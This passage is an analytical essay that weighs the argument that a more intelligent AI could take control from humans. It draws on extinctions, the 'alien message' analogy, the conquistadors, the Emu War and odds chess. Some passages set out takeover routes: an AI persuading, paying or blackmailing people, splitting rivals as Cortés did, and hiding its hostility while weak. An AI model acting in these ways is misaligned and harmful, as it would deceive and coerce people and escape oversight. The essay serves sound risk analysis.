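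This seems to be a recent reversal. In UT Austin's *A Big Brain Was a Good Thing for Ancient Carnivores*, the biologist Eric Abelson reported that among carnivores over the past 40 million years, a weasel-sized species was considerably less likely to die out if its brain was twice as large. He attributes the change to humans. Gorillas fit the modern pattern. They are clever by the standards of other animals, but that has not protected them from humans, and it comes with slow breeding, which makes it hard for their numbers to recover. A female usually gives birth only about once every four years.

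### When humans arrived

The spread of humans is the best evidence for Moravec's principle. Many large land mammals died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, as humans spread across the world. *Historical biogeography of the Isthmus of Panama* attributes the loss of most mammals over 44 kilograms in tropical America to people who arrived from Asia more than 12,000 years ago.

Other researchers are less sure, because people arrived in the Americas around the time the last ice age ended. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* (2026) dates the disappearance of South America's giant sloths and other huge mammals to between 12,900 and 11,700 years ago. The evidence there does not show whether hunters or the climate caused it, or whether people finished off animals already in decline.

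Islands give clearer evidence. People settled New Zealand around 1300, long after the ice age, and within about two centuries they had wiped out all nine species of moa, a group of giant flightless birds. Steller's sea cow, a relative of the manatee that weighed several tonnes, died out within 27 years of Europeans discovering it in 1741. Hunters killed both for meat, not to make them extinct, but the animals bred too slowly to replace those killed.

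Neanderthals were much more like modern humans than moa were, and their brains were about as large as ours. They died out about 40,000 years ago, a few thousand years after modern humans spread into Europe. Some researchers think modern humans outcompeted them through larger social networks, better tools or a more varied diet. Others blame swings in the climate or diseases that modern humans carried. Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered groups, so inbreeding and bad luck alone might have wiped them out.

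Modern humans and Neanderthals interbred, and people whose ancestors lived outside Africa typically get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. If Neanderthals disappeared because modern humans were slightly more intelligent, the prospects would look bad for a group facing a far larger capability gap. But nobody has shown that modern humans were more intelligent, and an advantage in numbers or social organisation would explain the disappearance equally well.

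### Animals that became more numerous

Some species became far more numerous because of humans. The world's livestock now weigh about 630 million tonnes and its people about 390 million, while all wild land mammals together weigh about 20 million. Humans have also helped rats, house mice, pigeons and cockroaches spread across the world. Biologists call such species commensals because they live off another species without helping or harming it much, though rats are arguably an exception.

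Moravec's principle does not cover these animals, which multiplied after meeting a vastly more capable species. Their fate depended on whether humans found them useful or failed to get rid of them. There are now about 1.5 billion cattle, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627.

However, a species' numbers are a poor guide to how well it does under another's control. Chickens are the most numerous birds on Earth, but most of those that farmers raise for meat live for only a few weeks, often in crowded sheds. So the fourth step of the second species argument can hold even when the controlling party has strong reasons to keep the others alive. Even if AI needed humans, it might still treat them badly, as humans treat many of the animals they need.

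### Could AI cause extinction in the same ways?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that the history of extinctions does not show that a more intelligent AI would endanger humans, because intelligence has not been the deciding factor. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped wipe out three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

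Richards and colleagues write that one species drives another extinct in only three ways, and that AI acting on its own can do none of them.

- **Competing for resources.** AI doesn't compete with people for energy, chips or raw materials, because people supply them. As Blair Fix also argued, AI systems can't maintain themselves.
- **Hunting or over-consumption.** AI can't physically hunt anyone. It could kill many people if it controlled weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such systems, and those would be dangerous even with an unintelligent AI.
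- **Changing the climate or habitat.** AI's carbon emissions are small beside those of construction or transport, and people decide how many data centres to build.

They add that a superintelligence would presumably understand its dependence on humanity and try to preserve it, as humans have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. They concede that a superintelligent AI might decide people were unnecessary if machines ran everything from mining to chip factories and power stations. They expect such an economy to take a long time to develop, with each major step giving people a chance to intervene.

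This answers the crude claim that more intelligent species naturally destroy less intelligent ones. It is weaker as a forecast, because nearly all of it describes AI's present dependence on people. Critics of the article have accepted that dependence but replied that companies and countries stand to gain by automating more, so the dependence could shrink one profitable step at a time. Richards and colleagues see those steps as chances to stop. The main disagreement is over whether people would stop if it meant falling behind a rival, and fossils can't settle that. Joy had already printed a version of the critics' reply, a passage by Kaczynski in which nobody seizes power but people drift into a position from which they can't withdraw.

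Moravec's scenario also does not require AI to act "on its own". His robot industries compete in markets that humans created, and humans trade with them until the humans can no longer afford to. In that case the first item on the list would apply while people were still supplying the machines.

Humans depend on plants, which gives them a reason to keep enough plants alive, but this has not stopped them from clearing forests or wiping out particular species. Similarly, an AI's need for some human workers would give it no reason to look after other people.

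Critics also argue that a superintelligence could persuade or pay people to do what it couldn't do itself. Richards and colleagues reply that the practical defence is to tackle today's manipulation through education and software, like the software that protects people from fraudulent emails. That is sensible advice whatever one thinks of the larger risk, but no one knows how well it would work against a far more capable manipulator.

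The list of three ways also leaves out disease. A fungus that people have spread around the world has wiped out dozens of amphibian species. Richards and colleagues mention biological weapons, but only as something that governments might build. They also write that they know of no non-human species that has driven a less intelligent one extinct. Cats and foxes have probably done this to some small Australian mammals, though only after people brought the predators to Australia.

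### How far the cases generalise

Most species that people carry abroad do no noticeable harm. The famous cases make arrival look more dangerous than it usually is, because biologists tend to study invasions that do damage, and animals that drifted ashore and died left few fossils. The hundreds of extinctions that humans caused amount to only one test of what an intelligent newcomer does, because the newcomer was the same species each time. Those extinctions may also owe as much to human appetites as to human intelligence.

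Among newcomers other than humans, damage does not closely track intelligence. The brown tree snake reached Guam in the 1940s, probably in military cargo, and wiped out most of the island's native forest birds. The birds were almost certainly more intelligent than the snake, but they had evolved without a predator like it. Native species are in most danger from newcomers whose abilities they have no defence against, and great intelligence is one of several such abilities.

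Unlike the snake, humans can notice what they are doing and change course, which matters for the comparison with AI. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, people had hunted gorillas and cleared their forest for decades, and about 250 gorillas were left in the early 1980s. After people began to guard the gorillas and treat their injuries, the number rose to about 600 by 2016.

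## The message from an alien civilisation

In the alien version of the second species argument, an alien civilisation tells humanity that it will arrive in several decades. Humanity does nothing in response, even though it has the warning that the moa lacked before people arrived.

An early version appeared in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014), a newspaper article by Stuart Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They asked whether, if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, humanity would just reply, "OK, call us when you get here – we'll leave the lights on". They thought the world was treating AI in more or less this way.

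In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris credited the story to Russell. In his version the message reads: "People of Earth, we will arrive on your planet in 50 years. Get ready." Some researchers say that nobody need worry yet, because superhuman AI is 50 or 100 years away. Harris replied that this is no reassurance, since nobody knows how long it would take to make such AI safe. If the safety work takes 60 years and the AI arrives in 50, the work should have started ten years ago. Harris also thought that people react to the subject with the wrong emotion. He said nobody would enjoy a talk showing that their grandchildren would probably starve, but people find death by science fiction fun. He admitted that he couldn't summon the right feeling either.

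In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell turned the story into an exchange of emails, which Time retold in a 2023 profile of him. The aliens write that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and get an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns. Russell's own forecast in the book was longer. The economist Robin Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, *Russell's Human Compatible*, quotes him as expecting superintelligent AI in about eighty years, although a single breakthrough might bring it suddenly.

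The message became more menacing as people retold it. In the 2014 version, the aliens said only roughly when they would arrive. Harris's aliens added "Get ready", and Russell's began with "Be warned". The 2014 wording is the fairest test of the intuition because it contains no threat, so readers who find it alarming must be drawing on their own beliefs about what superior visitors do.

The story is meant to show that the arrival of a superior party is alarming and that humanity is failing to prepare for one. Humanity would need to prepare even if the aliens were friendly. A government that expected friendly visitors in thirty years would still want to decide who should speak to them and find out whether they might carry diseases. Hawking and his co-authors wrote that AI was potentially the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and either possibility is a reason to prepare.

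The complaint about preparation is also more specific to its time. In 2014 the four scientists could name only four non-profit institutes doing serious research on the problem. One of them, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024, but by then the leading AI companies had safety teams and several governments had set up institutes to test AI systems. Russell told Time that "humanity returned to the office" at the end of March 2023, after he and more than 30,000 others signed a letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, though responding to the problem is still far from being ready for it.

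### Should humans call the aliens?

Scientists had argued for decades about whether visitors from space would be dangerous, without considering AI. Astronomers have listened for alien signals since 1960, and some also want to send messages. The British astronomer Martin Ryle objected in 1976 that aliens might respond by attacking. In 1999 the geographer Jared Diamond called the senders naive, even dangerous. He pointed to how humans had treated unfamiliar humans, chimpanzees and gorillas, which included killing, enslaving and dissecting them.

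Hawking made the same argument to a much larger audience in a 2010 television series. He said that a visit from aliens would go much as Columbus's landing in America did, which "didn't turn out well for the Native Americans" (Heussner, *Stephen Hawking*, 2010). He imagined nomads who had used up their own planet's resources and were looking for other planets to conquer. He concluded that trying to make contact was "a little too risky" (Centauri Dreams, *The Enigma of Contact*, 2010). He repeated the Columbus comparison in a 2016 documentary (quoted in National Geographic, *Stephen Hawking*, 2018).

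Jill Tarter, who directed research at the SETI Institute, which searches for alien signals, told Heussner that Hawking was brilliant but had no more authority on this than anyone else. Her institute only listened for signals, and she thought that whether to transmit them deserved a global conversation. Ian O'Neill, a space journalist, said there was an equal chance of meeting "a friendly race, like our own". That was as much a guess as Hawking's idea of alien nomads, and Columbus's treatment of the people he met gives reason to doubt that humans are friendly.

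In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) tried to set out everything that might happen after contact, sorted by its effect on humanity. They argue that because humans have had radio for only about a century, any civilisation that can reach Earth has probably had advanced technology for much longer. Humans would almost certainly lose a fight with it, and the outcome of contact would depend mainly on what the aliens wanted.

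| Effect on humanity | Ways it could come about |
|---|---|
| Benefit | Humans simply learn that they are not alone; the aliens share their science or advise on avoiding catastrophe; the aliens attack and lose |
| Neutral | The aliens hide, live too far away or have no wish to talk; their broadcasts turn out to be useless; they are a mild nuisance |
| Deliberate harm | Selfish aliens eat, enslave or attack humans; impartial aliens decide that the galaxy would be better without them |
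| Accidental harm | The aliens bring a disease or an invasive species, lose control of their own machines, or demoralise human societies |

Most entries in the full list are harmful, but Baum and colleagues warn that this doesn't make harm likely. They give no probabilities, because nobody has observations to base them on. People may also be better at imagining disasters than other outcomes. One of the accidents on the list is an alien AI that escapes its makers, so the debate about aliens had also borrowed from the debate about AI.

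The paper's most developed case for optimism is that old civilisations may be peaceful. Aggressive ones may destroy themselves early, so those that last long enough to explore the galaxy would tend to be cooperative. Baum and Haqq-Misra had argued elsewhere that no civilisation can keep growing exponentially across a galaxy, which would help explain why humans have seen no sign of other civilisations. The survivors would then be those that had learned to live within their resources, and would have little reason to take Earth's. The paper admits two exceptions: a civilisation that had collapsed, recovered and begun expanding again, and one that was expanding as fast as it could sustain.

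This argument is no reason to feel reassured about AI, even if it holds for aliens. It relies on reckless civilisations having died out over a long time, and an AI system would be new.

The paper's impartial aliens are a more useful case. They value something, such as life or ecosystems, equally wherever it occurs, and have no bias against humans. They might still destroy humanity if they thought other beings would make better use of its resources, or that its expansion threatened other civilisations. Aliens who valued ecosystems might side with other species because of Earth's extinctions. Powerful aliens with sincere moral principles could therefore be as dangerous to humans as greedy ones.

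Baum and colleagues advise anyone who sends messages to keep to simple mathematics at first and leave out information about human biology, which a hostile listener could use to design a weapon. Nobody can recall a signal once it has left, and whoever sends one accepts that risk on everyone's behalf. Much the same is true of building a superintelligence. But humanity loses very little by staying silent, so uncertainty about the aliens' aims is enough to justify not contacting them. The case against building advanced AI has to be stronger, because going without it would mean giving up the benefits that Hawking and his co-authors hoped for, including an end to disease and poverty.

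### What the conquerors had

Hawking's comparison differs from the gorilla problem because both sides were human. Columbus's arrival is evidence about intelligence only if the Spanish won because they were more intelligent. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo examined how so few Europeans conquered so many people. He says he is not a historian, but he later read several histories of the conquests and kept his conclusions.

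Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people. He took the emperor hostage, and the following year the people of the capital rose up and drove the Spanish out, killing many of them. Cortés found shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, while smallpox spread through the country. He came back in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, and took the capital.

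Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he met the Inca emperor in 1532. An epidemic and a civil war had already weakened the empire. Pizarro claimed to come in peace, ambushed the emperor's party and ruled for a while through the captive emperor.

Kokotajlo's post for AI Impacts adds a less familiar case, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. He had no help from plague or civil war. He took Goa and Malacca, but his attack on Aden failed in 1513, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in writing that he had completed the plan by that year.

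Kokotajlo attributes the conquests partly to the Europeans' better ships, armour and guns, though he thinks these advantages were modest. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he pointed out that the guns took about two minutes to reload, that the Spanish fought mostly with swords, and that many swapped their metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He attributes the rest of their success to "strategic and diplomatic cunning", by which he means skill that came from practice. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. He rejects the idea that the conquerors were born brilliant, because one small region would not have produced so many gifted commanders at the same time.

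Commenters objected that Kokotajlo had underrated disease. One argued that smallpox and other infections from Europe and Africa were the main cause of the conquests in America. In Africa, where people had immunity to these diseases, Europeans made few large conquests until the late nineteenth century, which suggests that disease mattered a great deal in the Americas. Kokotajlo at first added a caveat that such conquests might need times of chaos, then withdrew it after reading more. His best evidence that disease wasn't necessary is Albuquerque, but Albuquerque sought ports, and holding a port is much easier than ruling an empire.

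Local allies also mattered. Kokotajlo estimates that they made up 98% of Cortés's army, and they were most of the soldiers who took the capital. Tlaxcala and other cities had their own reasons to want the Aztecs gone.

None of this suggests that the Spanish were more intelligent than the people they conquered. An Aztec child who grew up in Seville would have learned to sail a ship or fire a gun as well as anyone there. The Columbus comparison is therefore not evidence for the first step of the second species argument, that intelligence is what gives humans control over other species. It also does not directly show that a more intelligent party could control humans.

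It is better evidence for the fourth step, that people under the control of others with different aims tend to come to harm. The Taíno of Hispaniola, the island where Columbus founded his first settlement, were useful to the Spanish, who made them dig for gold. By the time smallpox reached the island in 1518, overwork, hunger, violence and perhaps other diseases had caused the population to collapse. By the 1540s, Spanish writers thought only a few hundred Taíno were left.

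The conquests also show that a newcomer can win without overwhelming superiority. Kokotajlo applies this lesson to AI because people often assume that a system starting in a laboratory with almost no resources would need god-like powers to take over. Cortés had about a thousandth as many troops as the Aztec capital, knew little about the country, and had to fight off a Spanish force that had come to arrest him. He won largely by turning his enemies against one another. An AI with human followers might do the same without an army of robots. But this supports the second species argument only if intelligence would give an AI the kind of advantages that experience and weapons gave Cortés, and the history of the conquests can't show that it would.

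The same gap appears in a more recent use of the example. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humans would lose a conflict with a superintelligence. Quirk's review, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes them as saying it would be "like the Aztecs facing down guns". Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that the example concerns groups with different levels of technology. They argue that greater intelligence would produce strange new technology, which would then win the conflict. The Aztecs are relevant only to the second step, and even there guns are an odd choice, because much of the fighting was with swords.

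Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the whole book relies on vague theory and long parables where readers would expect evidence. They run a company that works on automating jobs, so they have an interest in the answer, but their complaint is fair in the case of the Aztecs.

### Is the fear a projection?

Some critics think stories of conquest tell us more about the people who fear AI than about AI. In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave traces the idea that intelligence gives people the right to rule. Aristotle argued that men who possess reason are natural masters and those who lack it are natural slaves. European empires later used supposed mental inferiority to justify taking other people's land, and early intelligence testers in America used their results to defend racial hierarchies. One of them, Carl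 Brigham, later admitted that his analysis of racial differences was baseless. Cave's earlier essay *Intelligence* (2017) calls intelligence a "fig-leaf" for domination.

Cave argues that it is understandable for people who grew up with this idea to expect intelligent machines to enslave them. He adds that affluent white men, whose privileges have long rested on a claim to superior intelligence, have the most to lose if something more intelligent appears. He notes that H. G. Wells made the same connection in *The War of the Worlds* (1898), where he compared his Martian invaders to the Europeans who had destroyed Tasmania's people.

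Cave also criticises Hawking's 2014 article for assuming that everything civilisation has to offer is a product of intelligence. He writes that for most of the past two thousand years, people would have thought this false and given more credit to virtues such as piety or hard work. This objection matters to the argument because it challenges the idea that intelligence was ever the main source of human power.

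The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, made a related charge against technology executives. Elon Musk had described an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries and ends civilisation to cover the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang thought companies already behave this way, pursuing one goal, crushing their competitors and ignoring the damage. He believed the executives' fear was sincere but that Silicon Valley had created "a devil in their own image".

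Defenders of the argument can reply that it predicts domination without approving of it. Someone who expects a thief to take an unlocked bicycle doesn't think the thief deserves it. None of the four steps claims that the more intelligent party has a right to rule, and Hawking and Diamond cited conquest as a warning. If the people the Spanish conquered had feared the next ship, their fear would not have been projection. Cave explains why certain people are afraid, which leaves open whether they are right.

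The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), on his blog Slate Star Codex. He pointed out that the worry came mainly from Nick Bostrom in Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that technology executives adopted it later. He also thought that companies really do resemble AI. Both can pursue a target relentlessly while knowing that people value other things, because nothing in the target rewards them for caring. If companies made up of ordinary people can behave like this, the comparison seems a reason to worry more about machines.

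Chiang had a stronger argument, which the reply barely addresses. He wrote that superintelligence is so poorly defined that one could as easily imagine a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who spends all its time proving theorems. As readers of Slate Star Codex complained, showing that Chiang's psychological claims are bad doesn't show that an AI would behave like a conqueror. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, makes the worry conditional on superior minds having "a human-like desire for domination". If the only reason to expect that desire in an AI is that Cortés had it, the charge of projection is justified. Defenders of the worry need a reason that would also apply to a mind quite unlike a human one.

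### What the alien story leaves out

Besides humans building AI, the story leaves out three differences between AI and the aliens. One is that the message gives no clue to what the aliens want, and humans could not find out before the aliens landed, whereas developers can study an AI system and test how it behaves before they release it, though the tests are imperfect.

Another difference is that aliens would have evolved independently. They might well share the drive to survive that evolution gave humans, but they would share no human culture. AI systems did not evolve by natural selection, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. This makes them much easier to talk to than aliens, and perhaps easier to misjudge. A man who helped recover the remains of the activist killed by a grizzly said the activist had treated the bears like people in bear costumes. Carlsmith expects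 AIs to wear human costumes, because companies train them to seem human and because they may have reasons to seem more human than they are.

Finally, the aliens arrive all at once, whereas AI has been arriving for years, and people can learn from each system before the next appears. This is an advantage, but the Spanish didn't come all at once either. Cortés reached Mexico 27 years after Columbus's first voyage, and he built up his power one alliance at a time. Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings allies for the next. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés when he first arrived, then joined him against their old enemy. After the war the Spanish treated them better than their neighbours, but broke treaties with them and ruled them too.

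## How much an advantage in intelligence can achieve

Cortés had better weapons and more practice than his enemies, but nothing suggests that he was more intelligent. The second step of the argument, however, holds that a party far more intelligent than humans could control them. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski (2016) doubted this in his talk *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, and used animals to explain why.

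Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking knows a lot about cats and can predict much of what this one will do, but if it refuses to go in, he can do nothing about it. Cegłowski admits that the example may seem unfair because Hawking was disabled, but says a new AI would have no body and would have to get what it wanted by talking to people. A very large capability gap might even make this harder, because the AI might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like cats. His second example is Einstein, who he claims was a burly man. Einstein could use force on the cat, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and the cat might well win. His third example is the Emu War of 1932, in which Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill the emus that were ruining farmers' wheat. The birds scattered, and Cegłowski says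 they won.

Matthew Graves replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argues that an internet connection gives a program most of the abilities a body would, because the program can use it to trade shares, send emails, make phone calls, rent computers and hire staff. An AI that needed a cat in a carrier could pay somebody to put it there. He adds that people are easier to influence than cats, because they understand speech and act on abstract ideas, so an AI could persuade, pay or blackmail them.

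The cat examples test whether intelligence gives control over a single act within a few minutes. Over a longer period, people decide where a cat lives, what it eats and whether it has kittens, and a vet with a towel will get it into the carrier. Graves is right about this, but his example depends on someone being willing to do the job. At least at first, an AI without a body would have power only through people, who could refuse to help if they knew whom they were working for and why.

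### The emus after the army left

The Emu War was much smaller than its name suggests. About 20,000 emus had moved into the wheat farms around Campion in Western Australia, and the army sent a major, a sergeant and a gunner with two machine guns and 10,000 rounds. The soldiers mounted one gun on a truck, but the truck couldn't catch the birds and shook too much for the gunner to fire. In the first six days they fired 2,500 rounds and killed between 50 and 500 emus. The government withdrew the soldiers, sent them back a few days later, and ended the operation in December. The major reported 986 confirmed kills, using ten rounds for each.

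Farmers asked for soldiers again in 1934, 1943 and 1948, and the government refused. It kept paying the bounty on dead emus that it had paid since 1923, and in six months of 1934 people claimed 57,034 bounties. Fences also became a popular way to keep the birds off crops. So humans lost to the emus only while using a bad method, and they already had a better one. They also did not want to wipe out the mainland emus, which are still common. Settlers had already exterminated the emus of Tasmania, King Island and Kangaroo Island in the nineteenth century.

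Graves's general rule is that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent and adaptive party. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now have traps, poison and birth control. He adds that scientists can release mosquitoes with a gene that makes them have only sons, which could in principle destroy a species. He seems right that methods improve, but rats are still everywhere, so better methods have not let people control the number of rats. Humans also had many chances to beat the emus. Humans would have less to fear from an AI that needed several attempts to defeat them, provided they noticed the early ones.

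### Measuring skill in chess

In games, unlike wars with birds, people have measured for decades how much a difference in skill is worth. Chess players have Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, which rise when they do better than expected and fall when they do worse. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, that player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For a gap of 800, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The weaker player can therefore expect about nine points from a hundred games in the first case and one point in the second. Each further 400 points makes the weaker player's share about ten times smaller. Ratings come from results, so it is no discovery that the player with the higher rating usually wins. But the formula does show how quickly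 a difference in skill can make a contest hopeless.

Chess also has an old way of making such contests fairer, called giving odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur who put his own rating at about 1,100, tried this against Stockfish, a program with an estimated rating of 3,549. With equal pieces, by the rating formula, he could expect about one point from 1.3 million games. He won nine games out of ten when Stockfish played without its queen, and two out of four when it played without its bishops. When it played without a rook, it beat him about twenty times before he managed a draw, and he needed about thirty more games to get a win.

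He was answering the claim that the details of a conflict with a much more intelligent AI don't matter, because nobody can expect to beat a superior opponent. He points out that, by the same reasoning, Stockfish would be certain to beat him even if it played without its queen. He concludes that a large enough advantage in resources always outweighs an advantage in intelligence.

Critics objected that nobody had designed Stockfish to play from a losing position. An ordinary chess program assumes that its opponent will find the best reply. When it is a rook down, every plan therefore looks lost, and it has little reason to set a trap. Volunteers working on another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions that play from these positions and have learned where humans tend to make mistakes. According to *Search-contempt* (2025), even the top programs could not consistently give odds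 to players rated above 2,000 before 2023. The paper also reports that examining more positions improved the earlier Leela versions at odds chess only up to a point, after which they began to play like ordinary programs and did worse. A new search method that avoids this problem raised their rating against humans by 150 points.

The results surprised strong players. The Spectator's *Man and machine* reports a heavy defeat for Hikaru Nakamura, the world number two, who had an extra knight. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the Leela odds programs on his home computers, describes a second match in which Nakamura had an extra rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) cover games against club players and other masters. In blitz chess, each player has only a few minutes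 for the whole game.

| What Leela gave up | Speed | Opponent | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 14 out of 16 |
| A rook | Blitz | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5 out of 14 |
| A queen, in return for a knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, a leading grandmaster | 14 out of 34 |
| A rook | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem, with an average rating of 2,166 | 22 out of 31 |

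Xiong won a $300 prize for his result. Several other grandmasters tried for it, and none came close to an even score. Leela, playing without a queen and with no knight in return, has beaten Jaan Ehlvest, once the world number five, by three games to one at three minutes each. That handicap was not enough for Ehlvest, though it let titotal win easily against a program that, unlike Leela, was not built to play with it.

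Extra material is worth more rating points to stronger players, partly because it takes skill to use. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but only about 600 to a club player rated 1,800. Weaker players are more likely to lose a piece by mistake and throw away the advantage. In Jerusalem, nobody who started with an extra rook won with an accuracy (how closely someone's moves match the best ones) below 97%, and some players lost with 90% or more.

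The size of the head start a human needs also depends on how much time there is to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) gives the results of the grandmaster Awonder Liang, who played with an extra knight. He lost six and drew four of his ten blitz games, but won one and drew three of his four slower games. From the Jerusalem results, Kaufman estimates that humans with an extra rook play about 600 rating points stronger in slow chess than in blitz. He estimates that to break even in slow games, a human needs a rating of about 2,400 with an extra rook, or about 2,600, a strong grandmaster's rating, with an extra knight.

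The games that people play against Leela online probably make it look stronger than it is. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of these games, points out that people who keep winning tend to stop or choose a smaller advantage, while those who keep losing try again. Leela also moves fast, and people tend to copy its pace. One reader, who had played only about fifteen ordinary games of chess, beat Leela after about nine attempts when it started without its knights and bishops. The reader explained that a program with only a queen and two rooks has few possible moves, so a careful opponent can check that each one is harmless.

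A little extra skill can make a large difference at the right moment. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026) simulated games between evenly matched players, one of whom could cheat by using a strong program for a few moves. The cheat's average score rose from 0.51 to between 0.84 and 0.91, depending on the rules for when to use the help. The players were programs set to a rating of 1,500, and humans are worse at turning a good position into a win, so the figures are an upper limit for human players. They offer some support for titotal's suggestion that humans working with a weaker AI they can control might defeat a stronger, uncontrolled AI.

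Nobody knows what advantage in a conflict between humans and AI would be equivalent to an extra queen in chess. titotal lists differences from chess that favour the more intelligent party, including secret information, new technology and betrayal. Chess pieces cannot change sides, for example, as Cortés's allies did. Humans, however, start with all the world's armies and power stations, and titotal writes that an AI would find it hard "to outthink a missile headed for your server farm". A reader of his post answered that a hostile AI would not reveal itself while it was weak, so finding it in time would already be a contest of intelligence. That seems to me the better point, since both chess players can see the board and know they are playing.

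### Where extra intelligence stops helping

A weaker player has fewer ways to go wrong in a simple or locked position. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, and a child who has learned the right replies can draw with any computer. Something similar can happen in chess. In a 2025 game that The Spectator describes, Leela gave up its queen to reach a closed position. Stockfish had stronger pieces and evaluated its position as winning, but it could not break through. A member of Kaufman's forum drew five of his fourteen games against Leela at rook odds, mostly by blocking the position and then moving his king back and forth. His method was less secure than a true fortress, since he lost the other nine games and Leela often accepts a draw when it is behind.

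Some limits on what intelligence can achieve don't depend on the opponent. In a chaotic system, small differences grow so fast that long-range prediction is impossible in practice, however intelligent the predictor. In 2023 AI Impacts illustrated this with pinball. Each time the ball bounces off a round pin, any uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold, so after 12 bounces it is about 244 million times larger. An uncertainty the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, is then more than two centimetres, about the size of a pin, and nobody can predict where the ball will go next. Measuring a thousand times more precisely would add only about four bounces. The weather is chaotic too, and meteorologists generally think detailed forecasts can't reach much beyond two weeks.

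Intelligence can sometimes get round a limit on prediction or computation without breaking it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) judges it unlikely that AI could predict chaotic systems or solve problems that mathematicians have proved no general method can solve. It expects that a sufficiently intelligent AI would instead undermine the assumptions people rely on when they trust such limits. Someone who can't predict a pinball's path can still catch the ball, and a town that can't forecast floods a year ahead can build a wall. So chaos limits plans that depend on a long chain of exact predictions much more than plans that someone can correct along the way.

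Experiments take time as well. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simple model in which an inventor must confirm a fixed number of improvements, each with a test of fixed length. The shortest possible time is the number of necessary tests multiplied by the length of one. Intelligence can only reduce the number of wasted tests. Suppose a new drug needs 20 successful trials of 30 days each. An inventor who wastes four trials for every useful one takes 3,000 days, and one who wastes none takes 600, so even perfect judgement makes the work only five times faster.

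This is a real limit, but the model assumes the tests must be run one after another and that nobody can shorten them. An inventor who could replace some of them with calculation, or run them at the same time, would finish sooner. The paper describes its simulation as a minimal model that is not meant to copy real AI development.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that even an optimal reasoner would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and warns against describing AI as if it were. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in open-ended, realistic settings, where no single best answer exists. That is plausible for questions such as how to live. But chess is far more open than noughts and crosses, and greater skill at chess keeps improving results well beyond the human level. Skill seems to help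 most in situations that, like chess, are complicated but still fairly predictable. War and politics are less predictable, so an advantage in intelligence probably helps less in them than in chess, though nobody knows how much less.

### Intelligence and rank among humans

If intelligence brought power easily, the most intelligent people should be in charge. Renée Adams, Matti Keloharju and Samuli Knüpfer tested something close to this in *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018). They took the scores of more than a million Swedish men on military service tests, sat at about 18, and looked at which of the men later ran companies. The median chief executive of a large company was in roughly the top sixth of men for cognitive ability, about level with doctors. On a combined measure of cognitive ability, height and psychologists' ratings of qualities such as persistence, he was in the top 5%. But the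 men in other management jobs who had a better combination of these traits than he did outnumbered the chief executives of large companies by more than a hundred to one.

Intelligence therefore helps people get such jobs, but other factors, perhaps luck, ambition, family or experience, determine who gets them among the many who are intelligent enough. Many of these executives must also have had smarter people working for them.

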